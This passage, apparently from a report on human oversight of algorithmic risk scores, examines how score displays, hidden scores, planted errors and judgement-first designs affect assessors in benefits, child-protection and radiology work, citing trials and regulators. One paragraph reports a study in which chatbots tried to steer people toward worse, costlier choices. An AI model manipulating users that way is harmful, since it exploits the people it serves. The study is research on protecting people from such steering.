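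The screen could also show which facts the flag depends on. The claim with a 25% risk is above the office's cut-off of 20%. Without the irregular income, its risk would be 9%, and without the move it would be 12%, so correcting a mistake in either would remove the flag. A claim with a 60% risk would still be at 31% without the irregular income, so checking only that fact couldn't clear it. An assessor with little time could start by checking the facts that would each change the outcome if wrong.

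An assessor who finds an error in the factors needs a way to correct it. If he marks the move as false and the screen recalculates the score, he can see how much it mattered. The correction should also be saved to the underlying record, or the same mistake will flag her again next year. But if he can remove any factor, he can keep removing them until the score matches his own judgment. To limit this, the office could require him to enter the right value and its source for each correction, and keep the original score on file.

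The wording can discourage assessors from treating a factor as an accusation. "Irregular income: more common among claims with errors" describes a statistical pattern, while "reason for suspicion: irregular income" reads as a charge against the claimant. Another line could remind assessors that the score already includes the listed facts, so finding them in the file is no reason to raise their estimate. Assessors would probably stop reading that line after the first week, so the reminder might work better in training.

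Listing the information the tool did not use, as in one of the Allegheny sketches, could help with a different problem. For the woman with the confidential address, a note that the tool has no information about why the field is empty would show the assessor that he needs to ask. The note has to be specific, because a general warning that "other circumstances may apply" would appear on every file and assessors would soon stop noticing it.

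An office can test whether its assessors use the reasons shown with a score by occasionally substituting wrong ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with doctors choosing insulin doses. In ten cases, the doctors unknowingly saw shuffled factors and contributions, which experts had confirmed made no clinical sense. If assessors in a benefits office were as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the list would be reassuring them without informing them. The test should use practice files or past claims, so that no claimant loses money because of a made-up reason.

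## Neutral displays and how to test them

Regulators who object to red bars and loaded labels usually ask for a more neutral display. "Neutral" could mean three things, which can conflict. It could mean plain, with no colour or wording that suggests danger or guilt. It could mean stable, so that assessors would make the same decisions if the office switched to another reasonable format. Or it could mean accurate, so that the display leads to fewer wrong decisions than the alternatives.

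### Plain, stable and accurate

Suppose the benefits office tries two screens on the same 100 flagged claims, 25 of which are wrong. One screen shows the percentage in black, and the other adds a red bar.

| | Black percentage | Red bar |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims paid | 15 | 3 |
| Sound claims refused | 5 | 14 |
| All mistakes | 20 | 17 |

People decide differently with the black percentage than with the red bar, so their decisions aren't stable. The black percentage is plainer, but the red bar leads to fewer mistakes. If refusing a sound claim counts twice as much as paying a wrong one, though, the black percentage does better, with a weighted total of 25 mistakes against the red bar's 31. We therefore have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before we can call a display accurate.

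A plain screen can also mislead by leaving things out, as when most of the Australian volunteers thought a 16% risk of a heart attack or stroke was safe. In its draft guidance, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the more drastic example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. By the authority's account, the ship's screen did not clearly show the plane's direction and did not show its speed at all, so the crew had to compare figures and do sums in their heads or on scrap paper. The authority blames the interface for the disaster, which probably had other causes too. Removing alarming colours would not have supplied the missing information.

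Decisions that don't change with the display format can still be bad. If assessors refuse every flagged claim whether they see "21%" or "high", 75 people lose money they are entitled to.

### The objection that every format influences people

In the same draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens writes that technology is "never neutral". Even a list without scores can affect who comes under suspicion. The authority warns that if an office sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face further investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

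Every display influences decisions, but some do so less or more fairly than others, and an office can benefit from choosing a better one without eliminating the influence entirely. Even hiding the score affects decisions, as the second Colorado trial suggests. If the office shuffles the list every morning, somebody still comes first, but it is no longer always the people from Amsterdam. An office can also compare two imperfect screens by counting the sound claims that assessors refuse with each.

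*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), recommends an interface that stimulates the assessor's critical thinking, which means pushing the assessor in a particular direction rather than staying neutral. It warns that even the colours of a display can lead the assessor to accept a decision hastily. It also advises against showing too much information and recommends language that is simple but not over-simplified. The EDPS cites no experiment to support the point about colours, although it writes in the same document that empirical evidence must drive the design of human oversight.

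### A plain score with a comparison group

The benefits office could meet the Dutch authority's objection to a bare score by showing "21 out of 100 claims like this one are wrong; the average for all claims is 5 out of 100". This wording contains no alarming words and gives the assessor an average to compare the number with.

But the designer has to choose the comparison. 21% looks high next to the 5% average for all claims, but slightly reassuring next to the 25% average for flagged claims. Both comparisons are correct. The average for all claims helps an assessor understand why the tool flagged this one, while the average for flagged claims helps him decide which file to open first. The office could show both, though the screen would be busier.

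The EDPS also recommends confidence scores, which indicate how reliable an output is. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and became much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The EDPS lists showing the system's confidence as one remedy, but the experiment, as the EDPS describes it, didn't test that. A second number could also cause confusion, since an assessor who sees "risk 21%, confidence 90%" might think the claim is 90% likely to be wrong.

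### Named risks in place of one total

The Dutch draft also suggests replacing the score with named risks, such as "risk of theft", "risk of burglary" and "risk of vandalism". The authority thinks this would make the assessor think harder. In the benefits office, "rent may be mistyped" would at least show where to look, which "21%" doesn't.

But names can be more alarming than numbers. "Risk of theft" sounds more like an accusation than a grey 0.21, so a designer who wants a plain display would need to word the risks carefully. Like risk bands, names without numbers also hide the difference between a 21% risk and a 60% one. An assessor may also find it hard to combine several risks. If a claim has three independent risks of 10% each, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Three separate warnings might look worse than a single figure of 27%, although no experiment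 described here has compared the two displays.

### Varied presentation and control questions

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes presenting outcomes in different ways and building in control questions, mainly to prevent routine. An assessor who sees the same screen hundreds of times may stop reading it. According to the authority's summary of the consultation replies, respondents also recommended control questions, along with "mixed results".

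The authority partly concedes the objection about influence, warning that presenting a decision differently could change the decision. It also reminds organisations to treat people equally. If assessors refuse 55% of claims in one format and 50% in another, five of every 100 people whose claims appear in the first format lose their money because of the format. An office might accept that during a trial of a few months to find the better format, but permanently varying the format to keep staff attentive is much harder to justify.

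Control questions don't have this drawback if every format includes them. One such question might be "What monthly rent did the claimant report?" The answer shows whether the assessor has read that line of the file, though he may have read it and still judge the claim badly. If each question takes 30 seconds, asking one on every file adds 50 minutes per 100 claims, while asking one on a random tenth of files adds five. Unpredictable questions are also harder to answer out of habit.

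Respondents to the Dutch consultation also wanted organisations to explain to assessors why they had chosen to show particular data in a particular way, and to avoid designs that encourage people to simply accept the output. One idea was to let assessors record disagreement with the algorithm, so that outside supervisors could later trace how a decision came about. Assessors could then note a doubt even when they had no power to change the outcome.

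### Hiding the score altogether

The Dutch authority also suggests adding randomly chosen files that the algorithm did not select to the ones assessors review, so that assessors can't blindly trust the selection. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) appears to do this, and also hides the score.

Foxglove, which had supported the legal challenge to the visa tool, began investigating a DWP fraud algorithm in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. They suspected that it unfairly targeted people on disability benefits. Three years later, Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reported that caseworkers do not see the risk score and receive a randomised mix of high- and low-scoring cases. It concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of reviews.

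Official documents on advances of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, support the account of what caseworkers see. New claimants can ask for an advance if they can't cover their bills before the first payment, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published that July, states that employees receive no risk rating and do not learn that the model made the referral. They get a mix of high-risk and control-group requests, which is meant to reduce human bias. The department's transparency record of December 2025, which has the same title, repeats this.

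Foxglove doesn't name the model it investigated, and it describes a score for each person claiming a benefit, whereas these documents cover only advances. Both probably describe the same tool, since DWP wrote in the fairness assessment that the advances model was its only machine-learning model in use at scale. The control group is also a random sample, so it could include some high scores. All of this relies on DWP's description of its own process, and DWP withholds how often it uses the model. According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model profiled about a million people in one year.

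The documents do not fully support Foxglove's conclusion that the algorithm has no influence on the review. DWP automatically approves requests that none of its fraud controls flags, so the algorithm helps determine whose requests an employee can refuse. The department's assurance that a human always decides can apply only to the requests it refers to an employee.

#### What an assessor can infer from the queue

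Assessors can sometimes tell that a claim was flagged just from being sent it. Suppose the benefits office hides its scores and sends assessors only the 100 flagged claims. An assessor who knows this, or who notices that a quarter of his files contain errors, can infer that each new file has about a 25% chance of being wrong, five times the 5% average for all claims. If the office mixes in 100 unflagged claims, about three of which will be wrong, the share of wrong claims falls to 14% (28 of 200). To bring it down to 5%, the office would have to add nine unflagged claims for every flagged one, and the assessor would be checking the whole caseload again.

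DWP's model is about three times as effective at finding fraud as the random control group. If half of an employee's files came from the model and half from the control group, a file in his queue would still be about twice as likely to be fraudulent as an ordinary request. The department doesn't publish the actual proportions. Other fraud controls also refer requests, so the employee would find it harder to guess where a file came from, but he would still have no reason to think it was an ordinary request.

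Hiding the score also cannot correct how the model selects people. DWP found that the model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals, although employees were no more likely to refuse them once referred. The model also made more referrals for some age groups, but fewer of them were correct. DWP planned to retrain the model. People whose referred requests were eventually approved faced a median delay of one day, which could matter to someone who needs the money for food.

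#### What a hidden score makes possible, and what it costs

The control group gives DWP a better check on its model than the Home Office had on its visa tool. The Home Office judged its colour ratings by the decisions of officers who had seen them. DWP also relies on staff decisions, counting a referral as correct if an employee refuses the request, but the employee doesn't know which requests the model picked, so its score can't influence the decision. The three-to-one result is therefore reasonable evidence that the model finds requests that staff independently consider fraudulent, although it doesn't prove that staff are right.

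People in the control group get an extra check even though nothing in particular counts against them. The savings are also modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's top official as saying the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request.

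Secrecy towards staff also conflicts with other advice. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) told the Dutch consultation that human intervention should be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The Dutch authority expects assessors to understand in outline how the algorithm works, and an employee can't understand a tool he doesn't know he is using. He may not need that understanding if he only weighs the evidence on a request. But if the model keeps sending him sound requests from older claimants, he has no reason to report a fault in it. Dutch guidance doesn't bind a British department, but a Dutch office that copied the design would have to explain how its assessors meet that expectation.

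Hiding the score makes most sense where the tool is used only to select which files to check. The assessor then has to find out whether something is wrong with a particular claim, and a 25% risk is not evidence of that. Child-protection teams, however, have to predict what will happen to a child, and the second Colorado trial suggests that the score helped them choose. Hiding it from them would keep the display plain but might make their decisions worse.

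### When a changed decision is a mistake

If a new format changes decisions, the old and new decisions can't both be stable, but either could be better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what an experiment needs before it can call a decision flawed. There has to be an uncertain state θ (here, whether the claim is wrong or sound), a signal about it (the display), a set of possible actions, and a scoring rule S(a, θ) that gives the value of each action a in each state. The best action is the one with the highest expected score:

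a* = the action a that maximises Σ q(θ) · S(a, θ)

where the sum runs over the possible states and q(θ) is the probability of each state given the information shown.

In the benefits office, a check costs €40 and saves €200 if the claim is wrong, so its expected value is 200q − 40, where q is the probability that the claim is wrong. Checking a claim with a 19% risk is worth −€2 and checking one with a 21% risk is worth +€2, so an assessor who sees only these figures should skip the first and check the second. That decision is correct even if the first claim later turns out to be wrong and the second turns out to be sound.

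Suppose a new format raises the share of claims that assessors check from 50% to 55%. That increase alone is not enough to tell whether the format has improved decisions. It has if the extra checks are mostly on claims with a risk above 20%, but if they are mostly on claims below 20%, it has wasted staff time and bothered honest people.

Participants also need to know the scoring rule. Otherwise one may try to save money while another tries to spare claimants, and a researcher could mistake their different aims for bias. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to support such a claim. The other 29 may have accurately measured what people did, but they could not show that a rational person with the same information would have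 decided differently.

This standard is harder to apply in a real office, because the assessor has the whole file and may have phoned the claimant. A researcher who knows only the score can't work out the assessor's best decision. For comparison, the office could use past claims whose correct payment it has since established, or have experienced colleagues decide the claims again without seeing either format.

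### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose the office assigns two formats at random and wants to detect a rise in refusals from 50% to 55%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the formats are really equivalent (the 5% level), and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The usual formula for the number of decisions per format is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

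The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual decisions vary. Because the difference is squared, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many decisions.

This assumes the decisions are independent. But a strict assessor is strict on file after file, so 100 decisions by one person contain less information than one decision from each of 100 people. If each assessor uses only one format and decides m claims, the office has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (identical). The table uses ρ = 0.05.

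| Claims per assessor | Decisions needed per format | Assessors needed per format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,560 | 1,560 |
| 20 | 3,040 | 152 |
| 100 | 9,280 | 93 |
| 1,000 | 79,480 | 79 |

Giving each assessor more claims to decide soon stops improving the test. The office needs at least 78 assessors per format however many claims each one decides. Comparing two formats therefore takes at least 156 assessors, and few offices have that many. The Pennsylvania sentencing survey had only about 33 people per format.

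A small office could instead give every assessor both formats, choosing one at random for each file. Each assessor's strictness then affects both formats equally, and the number of decisions needed falls back towards 1,560. But what assessors learn from one format may influence how they use the other. For example, if one format shows an average for comparison, they will probably remember it when they use the other.

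It is harder to show that the display format doesn't change decisions than to show that it does. With 1,560 independent decisions per format, the margin of error on the difference in refusal rates is about 3.5 percentage points, so even if the test found equal rates, a real difference of three points would remain possible. Before starting, the office should decide how large a difference it would tolerate, then collect enough decisions to rule out anything larger.

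### Planting wrong outputs

To test whether a screen helps assessors notice errors, an office can deliberately introduce misleading data or outputs and check whether assessors disagree with them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this "mystery shopping." The EDPS points to a similar technique in security screening, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments. Screeners immediately learn whether they spotted or missed each one.

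Planting errors in a tool's recommendations can help reveal over-reliance, which agreement rates alone can't show. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If officers also accepted most recommendations that the auditors knew to be wrong, over-reliance would be a much more likely explanation for that rate than the quality of the tool.

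The office has to plant scores that are too low as well as too high, and count how often assessors reject correct outputs. Suppose there are 20 wrong outputs and 80 correct ones. Assessors using one screen reject 16 of the wrong outputs and 8 of the correct ones. With another screen, they reject 18 wrong and 40 correct. The second screen looks better only if the office ignores the correct outputs, and it may just have made assessors more suspicious of every output.

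Twenty planted errors are also too few to rank individual assessors. An assessor who catches 16 of them has a success rate of 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Planted errors should not be much more common than real ones, because assessors who expect a planted error in every fifth file will be more alert than on an ordinary day. The EDPS notes that vigilance declines when errors are rare, and the test should reproduce that condition.

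Staff may also see the test as a trap. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm openly. It cites Polish job centres, where a handbook told employees that the system recorded every change they made. Fearing punishment, employees rarely went against the algorithm. An office testing its screen should therefore report the results by format and keep them out of staff appraisals. It should also use practice files or closed claims, or remove each planted output before any payment goes out.

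### Testing over months

A display that works at first may not work months later. Assessors may come to trust the tool too much, tire of its warnings, or learn when it is reliable. In the western US county, the effects of the child-protection score faded over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change.

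One proposed design randomly assigns assessors to groups that always have the assistance, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times. It was meant to compare assistance with no assistance, but it also suits comparing an old screen with a new one. The table shows invented results for the sixth month.

| Months 1 to 5 | Month 6 | Wrong decisions per 100 files in month 6 |
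|---|---|---|
| Old screen | Old screen | 20 |
| Old screen | New screen | 12 |
| New screen | New screen | 17 |
| New screen | Old screen | 23 |

When people first use the new screen, they make eight fewer mistakes per 100 files (20 − 12), which Wang and Baiocchi call the immediate effect. Once they are used to it, they make five more (17 − 12), which is the habituation effect. The global effect is the net result, three fewer mistakes than with the old screen (20 − 17). A one-day trial would have led the office to expect eight fewer.

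In the last row, assessors who lose the new screen after five months make three more mistakes than colleagues who never had it, perhaps because they have stopped checking something the screen used to show them. Wang and Baiocchi call this the skilling effect. It matters to an office whose software sometimes fails or whose supplier contract may end.

Choosing a format at random for each file can't separate these effects, because every assessor will soon have used both screens. Wang and Baiocchi show with mathematical examples and simulations that such a design can give biased answers when behaviour changes over time. Their own design removes the bias but needs more people to give equally precise estimates. An office with 30 assessors could hardly fill all the groups, but several offices that use the same tool could run the trial together.

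## Asking for the assessor's judgement first

Assessors who see a risk score before reading the file may never know what they would have thought without it, however clearly it is displayed. With some designs, assessors therefore give their own judgement first, or at least have time to form one. This is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency for the first figure or label people see to influence their later judgements.

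### Measuring the weight of a score

Suppose an assessor without a tool would put the chance that a claim is wrong at 10%. He sees a score of 25% and settles on 20%. The weight he gives to the score is the distance he moved divided by the distance between his own estimate and the score:

weight = (final − first) / (score − first) = (20 − 10) / (25 − 10) = 0.67

A weight of 0 means that he ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means that he adopted it.

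The office can calculate this only if he recorded the 10% before he saw the score. Otherwise it has only the score of 25% and his final estimate of 20%. Its record would look the same for a colleague who would have said 18% without help and also settled on 20%, though that colleague gave the score a weight of only 0.29. Asking them afterwards wouldn't help much, because someone who has seen the score may no longer know what they would have said without it.

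Giving the score a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since an assessor should move a long way towards a tool that is usually more accurate than he is. To detect anchoring, a researcher has to vary whether assessors see the score before or after recording their own estimate. If those who see the score first settle on 20% on average, and those who record their own estimate first settle on 13%, the order explains the seven-point difference. But the second group may also be anchored to its own initial estimate of 10%.

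The court professionals in Pennsylvania estimated each offender's risk before they saw the rearrest rate. For the four offenders with lower scores, their average estimates imply weights between 0.15 and 0.39. Nobody saw the rate first, so the survey can't show whether the order kept the weights low.

### Four designs

In the most direct design, the assessor opens the claim with the score hidden and enters his own estimate or decision. The screen then shows the score, and he can keep or revise his answer. The Douglas County child-protection teams worked in roughly this order.

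A lighter version hides the score behind a button. Assessors who feel sure can decide without it, but they can also click the button on every file before they start reading. A third design delays the score, for example by 30 seconds. This gives assessors time to form a view but doesn't ensure that they do.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call these three designs cognitive forcing. They took the idea from medicine, where a checklist or a compulsory pause can interrupt a doctor's quick first impression before the doctor decides.

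In "evaluative AI", which Miller (2023) proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, the assessor chooses a possible answer, such as "the rent is mistyped", and asks the tool for the evidence for and against it. The tool might show that the claimant's last three claims gave a rent of €650, which supports a typing error, and that she has moved since, which counts against it. It can filter out unlikely answers but need not recommend an answer. A factor display, by contrast, explains a score that the assessor has already received.

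### Predicting before seeing a risk score

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several ways of presenting a risk score to lay crowd workers in the United States. Of the workers, 1,156 estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss court before trial, and 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each worker read 40 short profiles based on real cases and gave estimates in steps of ten percentage points.

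One group saw no risk score, and another saw the score as a plain percentage. A third group saw a form with the score already filled in as the answer. A fourth group made a prediction, saw the score and then predicted again. The remaining participants saw the score with either the factors behind it or, after each answer, the real outcome.

Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

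| What participants saw | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own prediction first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, then real outcome after answering | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Predicting first gave the best human results in both settings, but the advantage over the plain score was tiny (0.03 and 0.05 standard deviations). That advantage was about what the office would gain by making the algorithm 1% more accurate. Someone who answered "30%" for every defendant would have scored about 0.78, barely worse than the people who predicted first. The pre-filled answer and the list of factors made no detectable difference compared with the plain score.

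Much of the advantage came from practice. Participants in the predict-first group scored 0.772 on defendants before seeing the algorithm's risk score for the case, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw any risk scores. Green and Chen suggest that participants had learned from earlier risk scores what a typical risk looks like. An assessor's initial judgement is therefore fully independent of the algorithm only on the first few files, which also complicates the weight calculation.

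Participants in the predict-first group treated Black and white defendants more alike. Participants given the plain score departed from it more harshly for Black defendants than for white defendants, by 2.3 percentage points. Predicting first reduced this gap to 0.6 points.

Another of Green and Chen's measures makes the improvement look larger than it may be. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, participants who saw it at once gave it a weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. In the predict-first group the gap was 0.07. But Green and Chen calculated the predict-first group's weights from each person's own first prediction, while for the other participants they had to use the average prediction of people without a score. If someone in the predict-first group rated Black defendants too high from the start, that bias would already be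 in the first prediction and would not be counted in this measure. The 2.3 and 0.6 points don't have this problem, because both are distances from the score.

Participants who predicted first didn't learn when to trust the algorithm. In both settings, they tended to rate it as more accurate when it had done worse on their cases. In a later crowd-worker experiment with a similar set-up, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) detected no anchoring and no difference in accuracy between the two orders. Green and Chen's effect was small, so it is not surprising that another study missed it.

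### Forcing people to think about carbohydrates

Buçinca and colleagues tested the three forcing designs on 199 lay crowd workers. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

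| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once removed the ingredient it named 64% of the time. The forcing designs cut this over-reliance to 48%, but people with no AI still did much better on these questions.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since participants did better where the AI was wrong, they must have done worse where it was right. By a rough calculation, their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing designs seem to have made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, as the flags did in the crisis-hotline experiment.

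The three designs did not differ detectably. Deciding first may be no better than waiting 30 seconds, or the experiment may have been too small to show a difference.

In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to chatbots that tried to steer them towards particular choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. Without protection, they followed the chatbot 72% of the time. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 54%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63%, which was not clearly different from either of the others. The study tested chatbots rather than risk scores, and responding to a warning is different from deciding first, but the result counts against assuming that more effort always gives more protection.

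*AI Watchdog* also cites two earlier studies of decisions made with AI advice. In one, cognitive forcing failed to protect people's decisions from a biased AI. The other tested partial explanations, which give some of the AI's reasoning and leave people to work out the rest. *AI Watchdog* reports that these reduced over-reliance less than full explanations did. This may be because leaving out some of the reasoning makes people think but also gives them less to check.

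### Radiologists who read the image first

Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of judgement and AI advice with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. An AI tool showed a confidence score for each finding and marked those at 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

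Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent and both the radiologists and the AI marked them as absent. It was wider among the findings that the AI had flagged, where 71% of answers agreed with the flag when radiologists saw the output from the start and 65% when they answered first.

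The red triangle itself seems to have affected how often radiologists identified findings. The table compares their rates just below and just above the cut-off, where the AI's confidence was nearly the same.

| AI's confidence | Triangle | AI's output shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Some increase is natural, because findings above the cut-off are slightly more likely to be present. But the increase was 28 points for radiologists who saw the triangle from the start and only 15 for those who gave their own answer first. The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more closely regardless of the AI's output.

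Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's assessment hardly used it. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, although they had disagreed with the AI on more than a thousand. The Douglas County teams, who also formed a view before they saw the score, rarely changed their decisions either.

This reluctance probably made the radiologists somewhat less accurate. The AI was right on 94% of findings and the radiologists on 90%, which implies that the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The radiologists had reason to dismiss some of its flags, though, because only about half of the flagged findings were present. Fogliato and colleagues also judged accuracy against the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists, which could itself be wrong.

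#### When clinging does more harm than anchoring

Whether assessors should adjust their estimates less toward a risk score depends on how often the score is right when they disagree with it. An assessor whose own estimate is 10% might settle on 20% if he sees a score of 25% at once, but on 13% if he answers first. Answering first leaves him closer to the correct figure if that figure is 10% because the tool misread a record, but further from it if the score of 25% is correct.

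| | Correct figure is 25% | Correct figure is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Score first, settles on 20% | 5 points off | 10 points off |
| Own estimate first, settles on 13% | 12 points off | 3 points off |

Showing the score at once works better if the score is right in more than half of such disagreements, and asking the assessor first works better if it is right in fewer than half. At exactly half, both orders are 7.5 points off on average.

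The radiologists' results fit this pattern. On findings where experts usually agree, when the AI was correct, radiologists who saw its output at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its output at once were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who answered first. Overall, the two groups' accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% and 90%.

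An office could decide when to show the score based on whether its assessors know things that the tool does not. Child-protection staff who have heard the call do, so they may often be right when they disagree with the tool. A new assessor in the benefits office, who has only the form that the tool has already processed, probably has more to gain from seeing the score early.

Of the 22 studies of over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded people's own judgement before showing them the AI's advice. This lets researchers see who changed their mind, but it may also make people harder to sway, so the studies could underestimate over-reliance in an office where the score is on the screen from the start.

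### Evidence without a recommendation

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments on evaluative AI. Some participants received evidence for and against each option, some received a recommendation with an explanation, and some received only the explanation. Participants given the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than those given a recommendation, but they relied slightly too little on the AI when it was right.

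Participants who received the evidence focused on it more than on their own background knowledge. That could be a disadvantage in the benefits office, because the tool's evidence, like a list of factors, leaves out anything nobody entered, such as why an address field is empty.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) includes the two further groups needed to show where any benefit comes from. Comparing people who see only the evidence with people who get no AI help shows whether the evidence helps. Comparing them with people who get both the evidence and a recommendation shows whether leaving out the recommendation makes a difference. Participants in that study saw the evidence only if they asked for it, so a hurried assessor using such a screen could skip it.

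*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) groups evaluative AI with cognitive forcing because both encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Assessors who decide first make that effort before the tool contributes anything, while those using evaluative AI have to think of possible answers and weigh the tool's response to them. An office with two minutes per file may not have time for that on every claim.

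### Time, dislike and who benefits

Fogliato and colleagues expected that answering first would slow the radiologists down, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a real difference. If a first judgement added 30 seconds to each of the benefits office's 1,000 claims, the total would be more than eight hours of extra staff time.

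The radiologists who answered first also felt that the AI slowed them down. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 2.5 for making them faster, while those who saw its output at once rated it 4.2. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, although that difference could be due to chance. The advice may have seemed less useful to them because they had already finished the work.

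The evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing is weaker than it first appears. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they did not like or trust them significantly less. The trade-off reported in the study comes from a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, describes a similar dilemma. A design must disrupt people enough to make them think, but too much disruption can overload them, worsen their work or reduce their trust.

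The benefits may also go mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants into two halves by this trait. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half that enjoyed thinking more and from 3% to 6% in the other half, though the smaller rise could be chance. But both halves became much better at picking the ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The gap appeared only when participants also had to find the best replacement. The people who benefited most were also the ones who preferred seeing the suggestion at once to using the forcing designs.

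This doesn't show that forcing would be wasted on half of an office's staff, because crowd workers may avoid effort when they gain little from it. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) warn in *Incentive-Tuning* that pay can become such participants' main motive, rather than the importance of the decision. Green and Chen paid up to five cents for each accurate prediction. At that rate, the improvement from predicting first was worth less than two cents over all 40 defendants. A professional who must defend a refusal may think hard without being forced to, which would leave less for these designs to improve.

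### Asking on some files only

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. In the benefits office, those cases might be claims just above the cut-off, or claims where the assessor can check something the tool cannot. An assessor would then give his own answer first on perhaps 20 of the 100 flagged claims and see the score at once on the rest.

The office could also ask for a first judgement on a random tenth of all claims, to measure how much the score influences its assessors. Experienced colleagues who had not seen the score could then decide the same claims. If assessors changed 30 answers after seeing the score and their colleagues agreed with 24 of the new answers, the score would be helping. If the colleagues agreed with only ten, it would be making the assessors' judgements worse. The office would still learn little from this sample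 about claims where the score appears at once, because having to answer first may make an assessor less willing to change the answer.
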